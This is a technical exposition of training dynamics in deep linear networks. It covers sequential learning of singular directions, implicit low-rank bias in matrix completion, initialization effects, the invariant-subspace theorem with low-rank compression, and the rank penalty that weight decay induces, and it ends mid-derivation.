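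Almost all of the delay comes before the growth is visible. With two layers, the direction of strength 1 needs 2.4 units of time to reach 10% of its target and another 2.2 to reach 90%. With three layers it needs 8.0 to reach 10%, but only 2.0 more to reach 90%. For three or more layers and a small start, the wait is roughly

a_0^(−(1 − 2/L)) / ((L − 2) s),

which is 10/s for three layers here. Starting ten times smaller adds about 1.15/s to the wait with two layers, whereas with three layers it makes the wait about 2.15 times as long.

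The rank of each layer rises one direction at a time. If we count only strengths above 0.5, each layer of the two-layer network has rank 0 until t = 0.93, rank 1 until t = 2.90 and rank 2 after that. With three layers, the rank changes at t = 2.68 and t = 8.13. Between these changes, the network stays close to the saddle where the end-to-end map is diag(3, 0, 0). From t = 4 to t = 7, the loss of the three-layer network falls only from about 0.50 to 0.46.

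The third direction has a target of zero, so its starting strength is an error that training should remove. A single layer halves this error every 0.69 units of time. Two layers need 500 units to halve it, and three need about 3,800, because the factor that slows learning also slows the removal of this error. A small start therefore leaves a small remnant in every unneeded direction, which is one reason a barcode of trained weights needs a cutoff.

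The delay is larger when counted in steps than it appears in the table, because the largest stable step size for the running task falls from 0.33 with two layers to 0.15 with three.

### Broad distinctions come before fine ones

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli use the same equation to model how people learn categories. In one simulation, a network with 16 hidden units learns seven features of four items, which form two pairs. All four items share one feature, the two items in each pair share another, and each item has one feature of its own. The singular values of this table of features are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1. The strongest direction treats all four items alike, the next separates the two pairs, and the two weakest separate the items within each pair. A two-layer network learns them in that order, whereas a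 single layer learns all four together.

The transition can be defined as the period in which a direction's strength grows from a small fixed value ε to within ε of its target. As the starting strength shrinks towards zero, the transition's share of the total learning time approaches zero in a two-layer network and one in a single-layer network. Learning in deep linear networks looks like a series of stages because each transition is short relative to the total learning time.

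Sequential learning can also make a prediction temporarily worse. A target map with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has strengths 3 and 1 along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The top-right entry of the end-to-end map is half the difference between the two learned strengths. Starting from strengths of 0.001, a two-layer network raises this entry to about 1.45 near t = 2, when it has learned mainly the stronger direction, and then lowers it to its correct value of 1. With a single layer, the entry approaches 1 from below. The total loss falls throughout training in both cases.

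### The equation for any loss

The scalar equation assumes that the network's singular directions already match the task. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. It allows any loss that is an analytic function of the end-to-end map, but still assumes a balanced start.

Let G again be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the end-to-end map W. Under gradient flow, layer l contributes Q Q^T G P^T P to the rate of change of W, where P and Q are the layer's upstream and downstream products. In a balanced network, these products have the same singular directions as W, and their strengths are powers of its strengths. For the r-th singular pair, with strength σ_r and directions u_r and v_r, layer l therefore contributes

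σ_r^(2(L−l)/L) × σ_r^(2(l−1)/L) × u_r^T G v_r.

The two exponents add up to 2 − 2/L for every layer, so summing over the layers gives

dσ_r/dt = L σ_r^(2 − 2/L) × u_r^T G v_r.

In the whitened, aligned case, u_r^T G v_r equals s − σ_r, and the equation reduces to the scalar one. For a given map W, depth affects how fast a singular value changes only through the factor L σ_r^(2 − 2/L), which speeds up large singular values relative to small ones. With two or more layers, the singular values also never cross zero.

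The singular directions of W can now turn during training. Arora and colleagues prove that, if the starting strengths are distinct and nonzero, the directions can be stationary only when they are also singular directions of G. Earlier work had shown the converse, that directions aligned with the gradient stay stationary.

A task with a single measurement shows how depth then selects among solutions. Suppose the data require only that W_11 + ½W_22 = 1, and let W start at 0.001 times the identity. The first diagonal entry feels twice the pull of the second. All depths fit the data, but at different points:

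| Layers | End-to-end map |
|---|---|
| 1 | diag(0.80, 0.40) |
| 2 | diag(0.98, 0.03) |
| 3 | diag(0.997, 0.006) |

The small difference in pull becomes a large difference in strength because the entry that gets ahead also grows faster. With three or more layers, the weaker entry would stay below a fixed ceiling (0.008 for three layers) even if the stronger one grew without limit.

### Filling in missing matrix entries

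Arora and colleagues tested this preference on matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries from the known ones. Streaming services face a version of this problem when they predict ratings. Infinitely many matrices fit the known entries, so the result depends on the training method.

The targets in the experiments were random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. Products of two, three and four weight matrices were trained on a random subset of each target's entries. All hidden layers had 100 units, so the architecture did not limit the rank. The random starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, the step size was also 0.001, and training stopped when the loss fell below 10^(−6) or after a million steps.

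A 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 has 975 free parameters and one of rank 10 has 1,900, so recovering either takes roughly that many observed entries at minimum. Products of two, three and four matrices all recovered the matrix almost exactly when many entries were observed, but the products of three and four came much closer than the product of two when there were few. Three and four matrices gave indistinguishable results in the more detailed comparisons, so the benefit came mainly from adding the third matrix.

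Separate experiments tracked the ten largest singular values during training. One used 2,000 entries of a rank-5 matrix, and another used 10,000 of the 100,000 film ratings in the MovieLens data set, a 943-by-1,682 matrix. In both, small singular values stayed small for longer in deeper products and then rose more abruptly, as the equation predicts. Training ended with a few large singular values and many small ones, and the gap between them was wider at greater depth.

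### Why no single norm explains the preference

One hypothesis is that training always picks the matrix that minimises some fixed measure of size. For products of two matrices, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that a tiny start and small steps lead to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. For deeper products, a natural guess is that training minimises a measure that favours low rank more strongly, such as the sum of the square roots of the singular values.

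Arora and colleagues showed that this guess is wrong. In the commuting case, the nuclear norm result holds at every depth, provided that training from a vanishingly small initialisation converges to an exact fit. In their counterexample, training reaches diag(1, 1, 0, ..., 0), but adding ε to the entries at positions (1, 2) and (2, 1) would also fit the data. This would change the first two singular values to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. Their sum would still be 2, but the sum of their square roots would fall from 2 to about 1.93 at ε = ½. At ε = 1 the rank would drop from 2 to 1, so training does not exactly minimise rank either.

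The nuclear norm does not explain the experiments either. When few entries were known, products of every depth ended with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the matrix of smallest nuclear norm. The effect was stronger for deeper products. Halving and quartering the starting weights lowered the effective rank further for products of two matrices but made no visible difference for products of three. Arora and colleagues therefore suspected that no norm would explain the results, and that explaining them requires following the path of training.

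*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) provided a proof a year later. It presents matrix completion problems in which, with probability at least one half over the random start, every norm grows towards infinity while the rank approaches its minimum. This can happen in a 2-by-2 matrix whose known entries are 1 and 1 off the diagonal and 0 in the bottom right corner. The determinant is −1 whatever the missing entry is, so the two singular values always multiply to 1. If the missing entry is 10, they are about 10.1 and 0.099. The larger the missing entry, the closer the matrix comes to rank 1 and the larger its norm. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) therefore treats rank minimisation as a potentially more useful description than norm minimisation. Given the counterexample with diag(1, 1, 0, ..., 0), rank minimisation is best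 read as a tendency.

### Layers that align before they grow

Random starting weights do not match the task directions, yet the scalar equation predicts their learning curves well if they are small. The reason is easiest to see with two layers. While the weights are tiny, the end-to-end map is close to zero and the error is nearly equal to the target map. For a task direction with strength s, let p be the hidden vector that W_1 produces from the input direction, and let q be the hidden direction from which W_2 reads the output. Then

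dp/dt = s q, dq/dt = s p.

The sum p + q grows as e^(st), while the difference p − q shrinks as e^(−st). By the time the strength has grown from 0.001 to order 1, the ratio of the difference to the sum has fallen by a factor of about a thousand. The layers therefore align while the network's output is still negligible. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan named this the silent alignment effect. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) rely on it in *Make Haste Slowly* when they assume alignment from the start.

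Braun, Dominé and colleagues, in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, solved the whole course of training for two balanced layers and whitened inputs, without assuming that the weights match the task. In a simplified version of their solution, W_1 = A V^T and W_2 = U A^T, where U and V hold the task directions and A is any invertible matrix. The matrix M = A^T A then describes the end-to-end map in terms of the task directions. Its diagonal entries are the learned strengths, and its other entries measure how much the input of one task direction leaks into the output of another. If S is the diagonal matrix of target strengths,

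M(t) = [e^(−St) M(0)^(−1) e^(−St) + (I − e^(−2St)) S^(−1)]^(−1).

In the running task, the first two directions start with strengths of 0.001 and a leak of 0.0005. The leak grows to about 0.054 at t ≈ 1.45, when the stronger direction is about two thirds of the way to its target, then fades to below 0.003 by t = 3. Even though the leak starts at half the size of the strengths, it barely changes the schedule. The two directions reach half their targets at about t = 1.33 and 3.60, compared with 1.33 and 3.45 without the leak.

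Braun and colleagues find that the leak stays near zero throughout training when the starting weights are very small and peaks visibly when they are moderate. When the starting weights are large, there is no peak, and the learning curves look exponential instead of S-shaped.

If a balanced deep network has learned a direction with the wrong sign, gradient flow cannot correct it, because the direction's strength cannot pass through zero as it can in a single layer. Braun and colleagues show that a balanced two-layer network retrained on the reversed task converges to zero and stays there. In simulations, rounding errors eventually push it off this saddle, but only after a long delay.

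### Large and unequal starting weights

Researchers call training lazy if the hidden features barely change and rich if they come to reflect the task. Large starting weights usually lead to lazy training and small ones to rich training. But the difference in size between the layers also matters, as Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, show with exact solutions for two layers. They assume whitened inputs, a hidden layer as wide as the narrower of the input and output, and an imbalance that is a multiple of the identity:

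W_2^T W_2 − W_1 W_1^T = λI.

This form of imbalance does not tilt the layers against each other. Adding λI shifts all the eigenvalues of a matrix equally and leaves its eigenvectors alone, so the layers can still share their hidden directions. What changes is the speed. By the conservation law λ stays constant, and a direction that starts out aligned with the task obeys

da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²) (s − a).

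With λ = 0 this is the logistic equation. If λ is large compared with the strengths, the square root is nearly constant, and every direction approaches its target exponentially at the rate |λ|. With λ = 10, both directions of the running task reach half their targets at t ≈ 0.07, so they are learned at about the same time, as they would be in a single layer.

The trained layers look very different too.

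| Target strength | In W_1, λ = 0 | In W_2, λ = 0 | In W_1, λ = 10 | In W_2, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.91 | 3.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

With λ = 10, W_2 has almost equal strengths in all three directions and hardly differs from its starting weights, so examining it alone would reveal little about the task. W_1 holds nearly all of the structure, at a smaller scale. Dominé and colleagues conclude that the layer with the larger starting weights stays independent of the task and the other adapts to it. When both layers start with large random weights, neither reflects the task after training.

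Exponential learning curves can occur whether or not the features are lazy, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at the weights. Braun and colleagues found that large but balanced starting weights give fast, exponential curves, even though both layers end up with the task's singular directions.

The shape of the network can force even a large layer to change. Suppose there are three inputs, one hidden unit and one output, and W_1 starts much larger than W_2. The hidden unit initially responds to one fixed input direction, and W_2 quickly reaches the best value for that direction. If the target depends on another input direction, no choice of W_2 can fit it, so W_1 has to turn. Dominé and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime, and find that the delay grows with the imbalance between the layers. If W_2 is the larger layer instead, the small W_1 can quickly align with whatever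 direction the task requires, and training stays lazy.

### Inputs with unequal variances

The scalar equation also survives for some inputs that are not white. The condition is that the input directions of the task are uncorrelated with one another, although their variances may differ. If a direction has variance δ, the equations of Saxe and colleagues give

da/dt = L a^(2 − 2/L) (s − δa),

where s is now the direction's strength in the input-output covariance Σ_yx. The learned strength approaches s/δ, but s alone sets the speed of the early growth. A direction can therefore have a large coefficient in the solution and still come late, if the inputs vary little along it.

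In the running task, suppose x_1 has a variance of 0.1, while the desired output is still (3x_1, x_2, 0). The covariance strength for x_1 falls to 0.3, below the strength of 1 for x_2. With both coefficients starting at 0.001, a two-layer network still reaches half of the coefficient 1 at t ≈ 3.45, but it now takes until t ≈ 13.3 to reach half of the coefficient 3, so the order is reversed. Rescaling the inputs, for example by measuring a length in different units, can therefore change the order in which a network learns.

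If the input directions of the task are correlated with one another, the equations stay coupled and the order has no such simple formula.

### Random and orthogonal starting weights

Small starting weights make the order in which directions are learned clearest, but they also delay learning the most, and the delay grows quickly with depth. Larger random weights with variance 1/d preserve the length of a typical vector on average, but Saxe and colleagues showed why this is not enough in a very deep network.

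For a large random matrix of this kind, the average squared singular value is 1, but the geometric mean of the singular values is only about e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61. Because determinants multiply, so do these geometric means, and a product of ten such matrices has a geometric mean of about e^(−5) ≈ 0.007. The product's average squared singular value is still 1, so a few of its singular values must be large and most must be tiny. The product stretches vectors along a few directions and shrinks them almost to zero along the rest, although each factor alone scales different directions fairly evenly.

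The same products carry the error back to the early layers. Those layers therefore receive strong updates along a few directions and very weak ones along all the others, so the network takes a long time to learn some parts of the task.

Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because any product of them preserves the length of every vector. All the singular values of the end-to-end map therefore start at 1, whatever the depth. On MNIST, Saxe and colleagues found that the training time of deep linear networks grew with depth for random Gaussian-style weights but stayed flat for random orthogonal ones. The difference was modest at about six layers and much larger beyond that.

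Another initialization worked equally well. Saxe and colleagues first trained each layer to reproduce the output of the layer below, then trained the network on the MNIST digits. This pretraining leaves strengths close to 1 along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If those directions match the task's input directions, as they approximately did for MNIST, pretraining also aligns the layers with the task. A network with 200 units per hidden layer learned faster this way, even counting the time spent on pretraining.

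These starts remove most of the sequential learning. If the running task starts from identity matrices, the direction of strength 1 is already correct, and with two layers the strongest one reaches 2.7 by t ≈ 0.5. But the third direction starts at 1 and has to fall to zero, following 1/(1 + 2t), so it is still at 0.1 when t = 4.5. A network that starts orthogonal therefore has to unlearn unneeded directions to reach the low-rank solution that a network starting small reaches by never learning them.

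### When depth speeds up hard tasks

So far, depth has only delayed learning. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, identified tasks on which it makes the later part of training faster. They study networks with a single output and many input directions, whose variances fall off as i^(−α) for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The target's coefficients follow i^(−β). The difficulty of the task depends on

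p = (α + 2β − 1)/α.

A small p means that much of the target lies along directions in which the inputs hardly vary. For a single layer, the loss falls in proportion to t^(−p). For L layers and a small start, Watanabe and colleagues prove that, once the network has escaped from the origin, the loss falls as a power of time with exponent

pL / (1 + p(L − 1)) if p < 1, and p if p > 1.

At p = 1, depth changes only a logarithmic factor. For a hard task with p = 0.4, the exponent rises from 0.40 with one layer to 0.57 with two and 0.67 with three. If these laws hold throughout, cutting the loss by a factor of 100 multiplies the training time by 100,000 with one layer, about 3,200 with two and 1,000 with three.

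The explanation is again that strength determines the speed of learning. Watanabe and colleagues rescale time so that it passes faster as the end-to-end map grows, and the loss falls as the power −p of this rescaled time at every depth. On a hard task, the map keeps growing as the network learns more directions, so rescaled time keeps speeding up, and more so in deeper networks. On an easy task, the map soon stops growing, and the advantage of depth stops growing with it.

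Bordelon and Pehlevan had predicted in 2025 that the exponent would be the same at every depth. According to Watanabe and colleagues, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived a relation between the growth of the layers and the speed of learning for two-layer networks, then applied it to deeper ones.

The exponents do not describe the escape from the origin, which takes longer in deeper networks when the starting weights are small. For hard tasks, the same exponents also hold with ordinary random starting weights, without this delay, but only when the number of inputs is very large. In simulations with up to 8,192 inputs, the measured exponents approached the predicted ones as the number of inputs grew, but did so more slowly for deeper networks. On a regression task built from the CIFAR-5M image collection, with p ≈ 0.48, the loss also fell more steeply in deeper linear networks.

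The theorem describes gradient flow, and training with finite steps may lose part of the speedup. As the weights grow, learning gets faster but the loss also gets sharper, so a fixed step size has to be small enough for the end of training. A single layer has constant sharpness and can take large steps throughout.

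## Bounding the dimension in which training takes place

Thousands of low-rank weight updates can add up to a full-rank change, but not for one family of starting weights. For that family, Yaras, Wang and colleagues proved in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) that each weight matrix learns inside a fixed subspace whose dimension is at most twice the rank of the target, however wide the layers are. In *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (2024, revised 2026), Yaras, Wang, Balzano and Qu extended the theorem to layers that start at different scales.

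### The invariant-subspace theorem

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- All L weight matrices are square, with width d.
- The inputs are white and the loss is the squared loss, so training fits the end-to-end map to a target map Φ.
- Φ has rank at most r, and 2r is smaller than d.
- Each W_l starts as an orthogonal matrix multiplied by a positive scale ε_l, so that W_l^T W_l = ε_l² I.
- Full-batch gradient descent trains all the layers with the same step size η.

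There are then orthogonal matrices U_l and V_l, which depend only on the starting weights and the target, such that after every step

W_l = U_l × blockdiag(B_l, ρ_l I) × V_l^T.

Here blockdiag places two square blocks on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. B_l is a 2r-by-2r matrix that starts at ε_l I and does all the learning. The other block has d − 2r directions, which share a single strength ρ_l. Their singular vectors never move, and their strength starts at ε_l and follows

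ρ_l ← ρ_l × (1 − η × the product of ρ_k² over all other layers k).

With three layers that all start at a scale of 0.001, the bracketed term is 1 − 10^(−12) η, so the strength hardly changes. The theorem also covers weight decay, which makes the strength decrease faster.

Because V_(l+1) = U_l, the fixed output directions of one layer are the fixed input directions of the next, and each forms a chain from the network's input to its output. Unlike the frozen directions that neither matrix uses in a two-layer network, these chains carry a signal, though a very weak one if the starting scale is small.

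The theorem applies to gradient descent with finite steps, not just gradient flow, and does not require balanced layers. If the layers are initialized at different scales, the imbalance between adjacent layers starts as a multiple of the identity, which is the form Dominé and colleagues assumed for two layers.

To illustrate the result, Yaras and colleagues trained three 30-by-30 layers on a random target of rank 3. The theorem predicts 30 − 6 = 24 fixed directions. In the first layer, six singular values and their singular vectors changed during training. The other 24 singular values changed little, and their singular vectors stayed where they started. They found the same pattern in the other two layers, and in the first layer when they added momentum.

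The starting scale in this illustration was 1, so the 24 fixed strengths were not small, and the weight matrices did not have low rank even though training took place in few dimensions. If the starting scale had been small, the matrices would have been close to low rank, since at most six strengths per layer could have grown.

When the step size η is too large for training to settle, even fewer directions may keep moving. Ghosh and colleagues show that if the singular directions are already aligned and stationary, the p strongest task directions can oscillate forever while the others stay at their targets, where p is determined by η. For three layers and task strengths of 10, 9.5 and 9, their formula gives one oscillating direction when η is between about 0.031 and 0.033, two when it is between about 0.033 and 0.036, and three when it is just above 0.036.

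### How the proof works

Let Q be the product of all the layers after the first. At the start, Q^T Q = cI, where c is the product of the squared scales of those layers. The first update to W_1 is therefore η times

Q^T (Φ − Q W_1) = Q^T Φ − c W_1.

The term −cW_1 shrinks every entry of W_1 by the same factor, so it does not change any direction. Only Q^T Φ, which has rank at most r, can do that.

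The next step is to find the directions that Q^T Φ misses. Because W_1 starts as a scaled orthogonal matrix, every unit vector v is one of its input singular directions, with the output direction u = W_1 v/ε_1. The update leaves this pair in place if

Φ v = 0 and Φ^T Q u = 0.

The first condition ensures that Q^T Φ maps v to zero, and the second that its outputs have no component along u. Each condition imposes at most r independent linear equations on v, so at least d − 2r independent directions satisfy both.

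These directions carry over to the second layer, where u becomes the input direction. The part of the second layer's update that involves the target contains the factor Φ W_1^T. Since W_1^T u = ε_1 v, applying this factor to u gives ε_1 Φ v = 0. The second condition likewise ensures that the update's output has no component along W_2 u. That direction becomes the input direction for the third layer, and the argument repeats up to the output.

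After the first step, the weight matrices are generally no longer scaled orthogonal matrices, but the chains are intact. The target maps v to zero, so the only error along a chain is the network's weak output. Correcting that error reduces the chain's strengths without changing its directions. The same reasoning applies to every later step. Each layer also maps the directions perpendicular to its chains to directions perpendicular to the next layer's chains, and this part of the map is the 2r-by-2r block.

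### Why the bound is 2r

The first condition on v excludes the r input directions on which the task depends. The second excludes up to r more, the directions through which the starting network affects the outputs that the task uses. The two sets generally differ when the starting weights are chosen without regard to the task.

The running task has rank 2 and width 3, so 2r exceeds d and the theorem does not apply. If the target is reduced to diag(3, 0, 0), r is 1 and one direction stays fixed. Let W_1 start at 0.001 times the identity, and let W_2 start at 0.001 times the matrix that swaps the first two coordinates. W_1 then sends x_1 to the first hidden unit, but W_2 computes the first output from the second hidden unit. During training, W_1 comes to send x_1 to both units and W_2 comes to use both to compute the first output, so training needs two hidden dimensions. If W_2 also started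 as a multiple of the identity, x_1 would already be in the right unit and one dimension would be enough.

In this example, each trained layer has only one large strength, about √3, with the hidden direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The bound of 2r limits the space in which the weights move, and their final rank may be lower.

A simulation by Wendin and Altafini shows the same tendency in a network outside the theorem's assumptions. The network had 11 inputs, four hidden layers of six units and four outputs. When the weights started near zero, each of the five trained weight matrices had four large strengths. When the weights started further from zero, the large strengths were not as clearly separated from the rest, so Wendin and Altafini suggest that the tendency towards low rank is limited to nearly balanced starting weights.

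### When the network has few outputs

The 2023 paper also covers a case closer to ordinary classification, in which the last layer has r outputs and all the other layers have width d. The target can be any r-by-d matrix if 2r is smaller than d. Every layer except the last has at least d − 2r fixed directions. Without weight decay, the strengths of these directions do not change, because the last layer sends the chains to zero and they therefore do not affect the output or the error. For example, with 784 white inputs, hidden layers of 784 units and ten classes, at least 764 directions in each of these layers stay fixed.

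Yaras and colleagues use this result to study how a trained network separates classes. They divide the spread of the hidden vectors within each class by the spread between the class averages. For K classes, orthogonal training inputs and a sufficiently small starting scale ε, they prove that each hidden layer multiplies this ratio by at most

2(√K + 1) ε².

The layers amplify the directions that distinguish the classes, while variation within a class passes through the fixed directions and stays weak. In the main experiment, with five classes and ε = 0.5, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation fell by a roughly constant factor per layer. The bound exceeds 1 at this value of ε, so it does not explain the result.

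### Training only the small blocks

Since the fixed directions contribute almost nothing from a small start, gradient descent can leave them out. The compression procedure of Yaras and colleagues has five steps:

1. Choose r at least as large as the target's rank, and draw scaled orthogonal starting matrices with a small scale.
2. Compute the gradient for W_1 once, at the starting weights.
3. Find d − 2r perpendicular input directions v for which both v and W_1 v avoid the gradient, as in the proof. Numerically, this means keeping the directions where the gradient is negligible, because it also contains the tiny term cW_1. Add 2r more directions to complete the basis V_1.
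4. Build the other bases layer by layer, using U_l = W_l V_l/ε_l and V_(l+1) = U_l.
5. Keep only the 2r learning directions from V_1 and U_L. Start each small block at ε_l I and train the product U_L B_L ... B_1 V_1^T, with these two outer bases held fixed.

For d = 1000, r = 5 and L = 3, the full network has 3 × 1000² = 3,000,000 trained parameters. The compressed network has three 10-by-10 blocks, or 300 trained parameters, plus 20,000 fixed numbers in the two outer bases. Finding the bases takes about as much computation as one training step of the full network, since both grow as d³.

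The compressed blocks follow exactly the same path as the learning blocks of the full network. The two end-to-end maps therefore differ only by the omitted chains, and the sum of the squared differences between their entries is at most

(d − 2r) × ε_1² × ... × ε_L².

With a starting scale of 0.001, this is 990 × 10^(−18), or about 10^(−15), at every step. With a scale of 0.1 it is about 0.001, and with a scale of 1 it is 990, so the approximation depends on a small starting scale.

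In an experiment with these dimensions and a starting scale of 0.001, the compressed network closely followed the full network's path and reached the solution in about a tenth of the running time. The practical benefit is limited here because the target is fully known, and a singular value decomposition would find its low-rank form without training. The method is more useful when part of the target is missing.

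### Matrix completion and the correction it needs

In matrix completion, where the loss includes only the known entries, extra depth and width both help. On a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 with 30% of its entries known, Yaras and colleagues found that overestimating the rank caused two-layer products, but not deeper ones, to overfit. Wider layers reduced the number of training steps. A compressed network could keep both benefits with less computation.

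The theorem does not strictly apply, because the first gradient depends on the target with its unknown entries set to zero, which usually does not have low rank. For example, the 3-by-3 matrix of ones has rank 1, but if only its diagonal is known, the gradient depends on the identity matrix, which has rank 3. A random mask preserves the strongest singular directions better. If it keeps 20% of the entries, the masked matrix equals one fifth of the target plus noise that averages to zero but tilts the singular directions.

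Yaras and colleagues tested compression on a 1000-by-1000 matrix of rank 5 with 20% of its entries known, using three layers and a starting scale of 0.001. With fixed outer bases, the compressed network diverged from the full network's path late in training and ended with a fairly high error on the unknown entries. Training the outer bases as well, at one hundredth of the learning rate of the small blocks, kept the compressed network close to that path, and it converged about five times faster than the full network in running time. This adds 4rd = 20,000 trained parameters, for a total of 20,300, which is less than 1% of the original number.

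Yaras and colleagues found that the compressed network trained about three times faster than randomly initialised networks of similar width, and in fewer steps. A likely reason is that its outer bases already point roughly towards the task directions, whereas a randomly initialised network has to learn them. Overestimating the rank hardly changed the number of steps, but if the estimate is much too high, the blocks become large and the saving in running time shrinks.

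### Signs that the assumptions fail

The singular values of the change in a layer's weights provide a simple test of the theorem. If the theorem holds, W_l differs from its starting value by the same tiny amount along every fixed direction, so at most 2r singular values of the difference can grow and the other d − 2r are equal. If those remaining values are unequal, or the number of large singular values keeps growing, training is not staying inside the predicted subspace.

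Non-orthogonal starting weights can produce a sloping tail. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) suggests that wide layers with random Gaussian weights approximately satisfy the orthogonality assumption. Gaussian matrices do so when one dimension is much larger than the other, but not when they are square, because the singular values of square ones are widely spread.

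This matters most in middle layers. Passing a signal forward through W_l and the error back through it multiplies a hidden direction by W_l^T W_l. If W_l is a scaled orthogonal matrix, this only rescales the direction. A Gaussian matrix generally changes the direction, so later updates can reach new ones. Yaras and colleagues expect similar results from any sufficiently small initialization, but they have not proved this.

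With a full-rank target, the number of large singular values keeps rising as the network learns weaker directions. Noise usually gives measured targets full rank, but the theorem can still be a good approximation for a long time. For three layers and a starting scale of 0.001, the scalar equation implies that a direction of strength s starts to grow visibly after about 1000/s units of time. A direction of strength 3 appears after about 330 units, and noise of strength 0.01 after about 100,000. Stopping between those times keeps training close to the smaller subspace.

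Inputs that are not white can also make the fixed directions move. Yaras and colleagues tried 300 random Gaussian inputs with 30 coordinates and three outputs. Most singular values stayed near their starting values, and their subspaces moved very little. This was a mild test, because random-matrix theory predicts that the largest variance in such a sample is only about four times the smallest. The ratio is often much larger in images and other natural data.

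For other losses, such as cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the end-to-end map is not simply the target minus the map, and it can gain new directions as the predictions change. To detect this, one can project each layer's gradient onto the 2r-dimensional bases from the start of training and measure the fraction that lies outside them. If that fraction grows, the outer bases have to be updated during training, as they were in matrix completion.

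The result can also fail under a different optimiser. The 2023 paper suggests that the theorem could extend to Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp, but the proof would need a different argument because these methods rescale each weight separately.

### Low-rank training beyond the theorem

The overview by Balzano and colleagues connects the theorem to methods that let the subspace change during training. The gradient is proportional to the difference between successive weights, so in the theorem's setting it stays in the same low-dimensional subspace, apart from the slight shrinkage of the fixed directions. In nonlinear networks, several studies have found that gradients lie approximately in a subspace that changes slowly. The GaLore method therefore projects the gradients onto a few directions and periodically chooses new ones. Adam then stores running averages only for the projected gradients, which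 reduced the optimiser's memory use by up to 65.5% in language-model training.

Another method, ReLoRA, adds a product BA of two thin matrices to the weights, trains it, merges it into the weights and starts again. Balzano and colleagues prove that with plain gradient descent, GaLore and ReLoRA produce identical weights at every step if ReLoRA takes the columns of B from the strongest output directions of the full gradient, starts A at zero and keeps B fixed until the next merge. By the chain rule, a step on A then changes the weights by −ηBB^T times the full gradient, which is the projected step that GaLore takes.

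This equivalence also holds for nonlinear networks, but it does not show that a small subspace is sufficient. Balzano and colleagues note that the theory of how low-rank structure emerges is still almost entirely limited to deep linear networks. Existing results on low-rank gradients in nonlinear networks rely on restrictive assumptions, such as reversible layers and small batches. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) extends the theory to two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, where the subspace again depends on the first layer's starting weights and gradient.

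## Adding weight decay or noise and seeing which directions survive

Without weight decay, the directions that end up large in a trained network depend on its starting weights and on when training stops. Weight decay builds a preference for few directions into the loss itself, by adding a penalty on the squared weights of every layer:

½ ‖Σ_yx − W‖² + (γ/2) × (sum of all squared weights).

In the examples below the penalty γ is 0.5 unless the text gives another value.

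### The price of an end-to-end map

Many sets of weights compute the same map W, and at a minimum of the new loss the network must use one with the smallest sum of squares. Balanced weights have the smallest sum, as Lindsey and Menon proved for full-rank maps. The same holds at any rank, because the change of hidden coordinates behind the conservation law can lower the sum of squares unless the layers are balanced. Every layer then has the strengths σ_i^(1/L), where the σ_i are the strengths of W, and the smallest possible sum of squared weights is

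L × the sum of σ_i^(2/L).

Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, credit this formula to Dai, Karzand and Srebro. Weight decay on the layers therefore has the same effect as fitting a single matrix with a penalty of γL/2 times the sum of σ_i^(2/L), as long as the hidden layers are wide enough not to restrict the rank.

With one layer this is ridge regression, which penalises the squared strengths. With two layers the penalty is γ times the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the strengths. With more layers the exponent on each strength falls below 1, and the sum moves towards the number of nonzero strengths, which is the rank. For diag(3, 1, 0), which has rank 2, the sum is 4 with two layers, 3.08 with three and 2.25 with ten. Weak directions approach their full count of 1 slowly. A strength of 0.01 contributes only 0.05 with three layers and 0.40 with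 ten.

When the exponent is below 1, the penalty is smaller if the same total strength is concentrated in one direction. With two layers, strengths of 2 and 2 have the same penalty as strengths of 4 and 0. With three layers, the sum in the penalty is 3.17 for strengths of 2 and 2, and 2.52 for strengths of 4 and 0.

With weight decay, the nuclear norm exactly describes the penalty that a two-layer linear network minimises, although it did not explain unregularised training in matrix completion. Wang and Jacot note that the regularised loss has only global minima and saddles with downward curvature. Gradient descent from a random start therefore reaches, with probability one, a matrix that minimises the data loss plus the nuclear norm penalty.

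### The survival threshold

For given strengths of W, the squared error is smallest when W has the same singular directions as the target. With white inputs, the problem therefore splits into one problem for each task direction. If s is the target strength and b the strength in each layer, so that the end-to-end strength is a = b^L, the network has to minimise

½ (s − b^L)² + (γL/2) b².

The slope of this function, L b [γ − b^(L−2) (s − a)], is zero at b = 0 and wherever b^(L−2) (s − a) = γ.

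With two layers, the second condition is a = s − γ, so the penalty subtracts γ from every strength and removes any direction whose strength would become negative. In the running task, both directions survive, with strengths 2.5 and 0.5.

With three layers, a nonzero stationary point must satisfy b(s − b³) = 0.5. For s = 3, the larger solution is b ≈ 1.38, which gives a ≈ 2.64. For s = 1, the left side is at most about 0.47, so the only stationary point is zero and the direction disappears.

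A nonzero minimum must also have a lower loss than zero weights. The two tie when

−sa + ½a² + (γL/2) b² = 0.

At a nonzero stationary point γb² equals a (s − a). Substituting this and dividing by a gives

a = s (L − 2)/(L − 1).

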